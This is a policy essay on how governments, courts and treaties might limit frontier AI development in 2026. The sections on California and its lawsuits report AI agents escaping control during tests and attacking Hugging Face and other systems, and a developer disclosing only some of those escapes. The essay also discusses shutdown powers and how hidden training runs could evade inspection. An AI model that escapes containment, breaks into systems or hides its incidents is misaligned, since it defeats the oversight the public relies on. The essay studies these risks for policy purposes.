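An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the federal government has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, and Congress has passed no frontier safety law. California and New York both let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule, once there is one that the state accepts. California's SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. The order did not stop New York from finishing its law, Illinois from passing one or California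 from adding two more in September. Preemption is now mostly up to Congress, where the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override some state rules.

In *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), California Governor Gavin Newsom responded that Trump and David Sacks were "running a con". This accusation about their motives doesn't answer Trump's argument about 50 sets of rules. A better answer is that the three frontier laws have much in common. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and pays for a yearly audit already meets the strictest version of two of the main duties. Levi and colleagues still see an emerging patchwork, and the laws could become one if more states write their own definitions. But publishing documents takes little of the time or computing power used for training, so these laws are a weak example of regulation that would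 let China catch up.

### California considers a power to stop a model

The laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors of AI companies. One creates a register of auditors, and the other a voluntary credential for those who can show expertise in AI risk. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the first law, said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." But neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), companies have an incentive to do so because an audit under the new system will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm done by a model.

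Nine days later, after the attacks by AI agents and the September appeal, Newsom asked for recommendations on stronger rules, some of which resembled parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed in 2024. The resulting report, which he released on 18 November, proposes an emergency shutdown authority and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). No state law described above contains either power.

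UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) describes a plan under which officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model before ordering a shutdown. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. The process resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act, but a state would act instead of the Secretary of Commerce, which would matter if a future Secretary did not want to act.

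Only the cap on self-improvement, among the state's proposals, is aimed directly at the pace of development. The governor's summary gives no figure for the cap. A related proposal would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. A state would need that information to set a sensible cap and to check that developers comply with it.

The report also addresses the problem of companies choosing their own auditors. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California might therefore license auditors and assign them to companies itself. It would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours.

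These powers would give California a binding limit, but for now it has only recommendations. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor who signs or vetoes them will probably be Xavier Becerra, who won the November election to succeed Newsom.

### States as plaintiffs

States have also gone to court under laws much older than frontier AI. On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and tests models, told the public that it kept those tests under strict control, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*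 (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the practices he calls illegal. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued. The total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. The two entities would owe a combined $400,000 for 80 escapes, or $5 billion for one million misled users.

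OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is a poor defence of the tests themselves, but it is true, and it points to a limitation of the suit. An order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Meta, whose models have also broken into other systems.

Two other sets of cases concern the pace of development more directly. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in November that the request was still pending. In October eight more states sued, partly to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure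 they are aligned with human values. If a court granted the states' request and took "ensure" literally, the order would be an indefinite ban, because no developer can yet give such a guarantee. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment even in Anthropic's existing models. A judge who wanted to avoid such a ban would have to decide how much evidence of alignment is enough, which legislators and regulators have not done.

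### The suit to freeze development

The broadest request came on 12 November 2026, when four non-profits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its own best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

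The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. It lets a plaintiff build on duties found elsewhere in the law. The argument runs as follows:

1. California's public policy is to promote safe frontier AI, prevent public nuisances and protect computers from intruders.
2. The companies are developing systems that they do not understand and cannot control, as the summer's attacks showed.
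3. They are responsible for what those systems do, because California law does not let a developer plead that its AI caused the harm autonomously.
4. Their conduct is therefore an unfair or unlawful business practice, and a judge can forbid it.

Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. The plaintiffs cite Anthropic's 10 November filing with the securities regulator, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also quote Dario Amodei and Elon Musk on the destruction of civilisation. These statements are stronger evidence that the companies knew of the danger than that the next model will cause it.

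To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the plaintiffs must first show that they have lost money or property, as any private party must. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this requirement may be easier to meet than it looks.

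The companies are also likely to argue that the decision belongs to elected politicians. OpenAI did so when a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company had shown that it was safe. OpenAI called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the President, according to the plaintiff's account in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. In San Francisco the companies could add that California already chose transparency over a halt in SB 53. The plaintiffs can reply that the legislature wrote in SB 53 that its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit any remedy.

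The hardest part would be the court order. A judge would have to decide whether a model that is better at biology and worse at coding is "more capable", and would need staff who could check. The order would also hold each company at its current level, so the leader would keep its lead over the other four, while Amazon, Microsoft and foreign developers could keep advancing and overtake all five. A narrower order, such as one requiring better isolation during tests, is easier to imagine.

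Still, a court order would bind five rivals at once, without the antitrust risk of an agreement between them. The subscribers' lawsuit already accuses four of the five of agreeing to slow down, so those four are now defendants in both cases.

Tom's Guide pointed out in *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* that the filing imposed no restriction. The companies can keep training models unless a judge grants the injunction.

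### Votes on data centres

Local governments have even less power over models than states do. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But communities do have a say over what gets built on their land, and on 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures, 40 of which went in favour of new limits or requirements. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers count up to 46 measures.

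Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes the results as bans and halts, but many of the measures were narrower. A common one, especially in the Midwest, caps a site's electrical demand at 25 megawatts, and some others last only 180 days. Kansas had some of the strictest measures. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) mentions a ten-year ban there on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can lift that ban.

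Even the 25-megawatt cap allows a good deal of training. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a site at the cap can run almost 18,000 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 65 days at full capacity. The cap does rule out the largest projects, such as a one-gigawatt site, which uses 40 times as much power as the cap allows.

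So far local refusals seem to have relocated AI development more than slowed it. More than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. The delayed capacity is about 6% of the expected total. If capacity were doubling every year, that shortfall would set it back by about a month.

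That estimate may be too low for later years. State law often protects projects that already have their approvals, so the November votes will mostly affect sites not yet proposed. Tom's Hardware also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest ones face delays. This shift is partly relocation, but a company that has to assemble its computing power from many small sites will probably pay more and wait longer. National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will gain value for the same reason, which would favour companies that already have them.

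If enough communities refused to host data centres, companies would build some of them abroad. The United States would then lose part of its lead in data centres, though American companies could keep their lead in models by renting capacity there. The votes are also an imprecise way to control frontier AI development, because a cap on electricity applies equally to computers that train models and those that stream films.

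### Opinion and money

Polls, like the votes, showed opposition to data centres. In an August survey published by Heatmap, 75% of the public opposed data centres in their own communities, The New Republic reported. Pew found that six in ten adults would not be comfortable with a new one in their area, and 58% disliked politicians who supported building them near respondents' homes, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Opposition was lower in Ohio, where an October poll by Ohio Northern University found 55% against data centres in their communities and 57% in favour of legal restrictions and caps on the power that very large ones may use.

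These questions are about nearby data centres. People who want faster AI progress can still object to a higher electricity bill, and accepting a data centre doesn't rule out a fear of superintelligence. Organisers and pollsters heard mostly about bills, the power grid, water and noise. The answers are therefore weak evidence that the public wants frontier models to advance more slowly, and they don't show whether people would leave that decision to companies, states or Washington. They also don't test the race argument. To test it, pollsters would have to ask half of a sample a question that mentions China and the other half the same question without China.

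The industry spent heavily against the measures. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group on one side of the dispute, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even a much smaller advantage would make the result striking. Capital B reports that Musk alone spent $474 million on the midterms, but this went to Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI, so not all of it was spending against AI rules. AI companies also spent millions of dollars on both sides of races in Ohio.

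Campaign spending may have less influence on a town vote about a particular piece of land than on a race for Congress, where few voters choose a candidate because of AI alone. But in Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points in a state that Trump had carried three times. In Texas, voters elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who wants an immediate moratorium on data centres. Keith Durkin, who directs the institute behind the Ohio poll, warned against attributing the results too directly to one issue, though candidates in the next election may still do so.

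## China, Europe, Britain and agreements between governments

An American limit would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so the race argument depends on what other governments do. China and the European Union have binding rules that can keep a model from the public, and Britain has promised some. None of the three limits how fast a company may improve its models or how much computing power it may use to train them.

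### China controls release

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, oversees AI services under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a service that can influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice officials also test the service, and the company waits for them to accept the filing before it launches. They had accepted filings for 346 services by the end of March 2025.

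The tests are mostly about content, so a model could pass them and still be dangerously good at breaking into computers. Under a technical standard from 2024, a company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

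The Interim Measures exempt anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A company can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally to build the next one. But the Chinese government has other ways to stop a training run. It faces no hostile legislature and few obstacles in court, so it could probably impose a limit faster than Washington could.

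Chinese officials do discuss more serious dangers. A national standards committee included loss of human control in the safety framework it revised in September 2025, though the framework is only guidance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a July 2026 discussion disagreed about what this means for policy. Some thought Beijing would take catastrophic risk seriously only once it saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought recent American models and government actions had already begun to change its position.

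### What Beijing has said about slowing down

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025. In its 13 points, the government asks countries to build computing infrastructure, share open-source models and help poorer nations develop their own AI, with the United Nations in a central role. On safety, it proposes risk assessments, a system of tests and sharing information about threats. It does not propose limits on AI training or capability.

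China's most definite national goal for AI is to have AI-powered technology in 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030. WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reports this target, along with hundreds of billions in state-led funds to support the industry. China might still reach the goal if development of frontier models slowed, since its companies could spread the models they already have.

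Several people have misreported China's reaction to Dario Amodei's September essay. The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from a 13 September editorial in the state-run Global Times, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The newsletter writer Alberto attributed it to Xi Jinping. The Global Times is often more combative than the government, and its editorials are not official statements.

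China's foreign ministry replied a day later, when a Reuters reporter asked about the essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for open and inclusive development and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). He was criticizing Amodei's language about China, and he neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. WVIA nevertheless reported that a government spokesperson had dismissed the proposal as unfair.

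Another senior official, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, published an article on the day of Amodei's essay. The official accused "certain nations" of using AI to hold back others, but also wanted China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

Xi's own remarks have been milder. At the White House on 24 September he said that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. He used much the same words in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for closer coordination on safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi has not proposed a limit on training, though a government could use the principle of human control to justify one.

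### The European Union can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models that fall below the threshold.

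The developer must test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can enforce these duties in several steps:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. The Commission may therefore hear of a model before its training ends.
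2. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger.
3. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary.
4. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

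For a company with revenue of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, though models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

This is a binding limit on release in Europe. The Commission cannot stop a company from selling the same model elsewhere or training its successor, and the Act generally exempts research before a model goes on the market. The model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was never meant for release, so the Act would probably not have covered it.

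In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, and Meta refused. Each company sets its own standard for what is acceptable, as under the Seoul commitments. But the Commission can now examine how a company reached its judgement, which nobody could do under those commitments.

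European officials also worry about falling behind. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including very large data centres, and in November it proposed easing several digital laws to make European companies more competitive. Tanner and colleagues report that the resulting amendments, which the EU finalised in 2026, moved the main date for the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Those uses include sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit. The delay does not apply to the duties for the most capable models, so the EU eased the rules for competitiveness mainly where they apply to ordinary businesses.

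### Britain's promised bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After it won the election that July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, mentioned suitable legislation but included no bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that within a year a law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers.

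The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year so that they could write a broader law that would also cover copyright. There were reasons to wait, since Britain might have lost investment or early access to models if American companies disliked the law. Britain also declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, saying that the text did not deal adequately with global governance and national security.

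The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has more technical experience than most regulators. It helped test Fable's safeguards before launch and assessed the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But it depends on companies for access to unreleased models and cannot block their release. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published full safety information. Google denied this. The institute had no power to penalise the company even if the politicians were right.

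| | What the binding rules cover | Who can keep a model from the public because of them | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Public services, mainly their content | The internet regulator, before launch | None in the published rules |
| European Union | Models on the EU market and their systemic risks | The Commission, mostly after release | None in the Act; signatories of the code judge for themselves |
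| Britain | No law specific to frontier models | Nobody | None |

### The meetings of summer 2026

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

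The consultations beforehand help explain why the dialogue produced no limit. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At least until something goes badly wrong, a country with few chips and no frontier developer has more to gain from access to AI than from slower development at the frontier.

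A UN panel of 40 scientists presented its first report at the meeting. It estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A limit on those two countries alone would therefore cover most of the computing power needed for frontier training. The panel's leaders declined to recommend policies because they wanted to keep its evidence out of politics. The dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, and its mandate covers no sessions after that.

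China and the United States were also building separate groups. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. No Western country joined, and some of the experts Tanner and colleagues heard from thought the organization was mostly for show. In June the United States had persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI. After the US government acted against Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica, the US partnership on chips and other supplies, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

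The G20, a group of large economies, met in North Carolina in September under American leadership. The meeting produced the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a blank form for pledging to invest voluntarily in training workers for jobs that use AI. It does not mention dangerous models or the pace of development.

### A hotline and "joint guardrails"

Contacts between the US and China produced more on safety. Their officials discussed AI the weekend before Xi's state visit in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but the Biden administration had held one with China in Geneva in May 2024.

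Trump wrote on the morning of 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The next day the White House published a fact sheet on what the two leaders had agreed. It announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment (CNA, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). China's own account of the talks was vaguer. In it, Xi said that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

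Suppose an American company's agents escaped during a test and shut down a Chinese port. Beijing might think it was under attack, and a quick call explaining the accident could prevent retaliation. But Washington could explain the accident only if it knew about the escape, and no federal law requires a developer to report one. The developer may not know right away either. OpenAI took days to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own test. The channel would work much better if companies in both countries gave their own governments this information. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

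Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up this hotline in June 1963, and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests followed within seven weeks. But negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so little of the treaty can be credited to the hotline.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in the written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump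 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

On 20 November Trump said AI might be "too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), and the Chinese account of the meeting in the Global Times mentions only communication and coordination. In Shenzhen that same week Trump had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he dislikes rules made by many countries but would accept some made with Xi. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen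 even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

If the guardrails are shared tests and warnings, each side can follow them without trusting the other much. A limit on training would require more trust, because a country that keeps to it could lose its lead to one that cheats.

### What inspectors could count

Amodei's September essay described four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to SALT, the Soviet-American talks on limiting nuclear missiles. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, thinks the comparison fails. He argues that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement, and a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one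 where it is answering questions about recipes.

His other example is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to permit. Both continued testing underground until the early 1990s. The treaty reduced fallout, but it did not stop either country from developing new weapons.

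The history of SALT supports Sinha's argument more than he says. The 1972 agreement limited launchers (silos and submarine tubes) because satellites could see them. Each side promised not to hide its launchers or interfere with the other's satellites. Both then expanded their arsenals while staying within the launcher limit, by putting more warheads on each missile.

A limit on computing power could fail in the same way. Suppose two countries agree to train no model with more than 10^26 operations, and training methods become three times as efficient every year. After two years, a legal training run would produce a model that would have needed nine times as many operations when the agreement began. The agreement would have slowed progress without stopping it, and inspectors who counted only operations would miss the improvement.

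How easily a country could hide a training run depends on the size of the run. The figures below assume chips that perform 10^15 operations a second at full capacity, draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, and finish the work in about four months.

| Size of training run | Chips needed | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (the EU's threshold) | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
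| 10^26 operations (California's threshold) | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10^28 operations | 1 million | 1.4 gigawatts |

Satellite images would almost certainly show the site in the bottom row, with its cooling plant and power lines, and would probably show the one above it. The equipment for the smallest run would fit on one floor of an office building. An agreement that covers only the largest training runs is therefore much easier to check than one that uses today's legal thresholds.

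Counting chips would help with smaller sites, since only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. But the count would have to be very accurate. If a country had a million such chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in four months. Smugglers have already moved American chips into China, so an error of 1% is plausible.

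### How ready the methods are

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six ways to check what chips are being used for without revealing a company's secrets. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. The methods are largely independent, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. The researchers concluded that countries could eventually use these methods to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment.

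The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a stricter approach in November 2025, in a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and make countries register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, even the largest cluster exempt from registration would need about two years to reach the training limit. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which would otherwise make a fixed limit weaker every year. But inspectors would then have to monitor researchers as well as data centres, and new ideas are much easier to hide.

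METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace is the closest anyone has come to measuring self-improvement. Sinha writes that nobody has built the necessary speedometer, but METR's work suggests that a crude one is possible. METR needed long access to internal data and staff, however, and its plausible range ran from well below a doubling to well above it, so it could not have said whether Anthropic had broken a treaty that capped the speedup at twofold. Beijing and Washington would also have to admit each other's inspectors, or inspectors both trusted, into companies that each regards as important to its security.

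| What an agreement might limit | How the other side could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Release of open-weight models | Download the model and test it | Possible now |
| Very large data centres | Satellite images and power records | Largely possible now |
| Total number of advanced chips | Factory and customs records, inspections | Partly possible; smuggling is a problem |
| What a data centre is training | Monitoring devices, logs and inspections | Needs more development and testing |
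| Rate of self-improvement | Long access to internal data and staff | Rough estimates only |

### Whether China would slow down

"China will not slow" can mean that China would keep going if the United States slowed alone. Some evidence supports this. No published Chinese rule limits training, the state is paying for rapid growth, and Xi has not asked Chinese companies to hold back. It can also mean that China would refuse a joint limit that both sides could check. This second claim is untested because Washington has never offered such a limit. Trump went into the September summit wanting to leave AI as it was, and Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

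Xi's remarks about human control are weak evidence of what he would accept, since making them required no sacrifice. China's restrictions on H200 imports are more informative. Beijing gave up some speed in training AI to help its own chipmakers, because it cared more about self-sufficiency. Since the goal wasn't safety, this doesn't show that China would slow down to reduce a danger, but it is evidence against the idea that China will always develop AI as fast as it can.

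A joint limit would also have to be acceptable to the country that is behind. Suppose the United States is one generation ahead, which is six months at the present pace. If both countries agreed to produce a new generation only every nine months, the United States would stay one generation ahead and its lead would grow to nine months, so China would have little reason to sign. If both agreed to stop at the same level of capability, China would catch up, which is what American opponents of a slowdown fear.

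Amodei wants China to cooperate while the United States withholds its best chips from China, which makes an agreement harder to reach. Sinha objects that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the side that is behind stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American rule of 16 November on rented computing power, and China would probably want such controls relaxed in return for accepting a limit on training.

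The limits that are easiest to check would affect China and the United States unequally. A ban on releasing the most dangerous open-weight models would mainly restrict China, whose companies make the strongest open-weight models and whose government promotes them abroad. A cap on very large data centres would mainly restrict the United States, which has five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Each government could reasonably reject the limit that restricts it more, but both might accept the two limits together.
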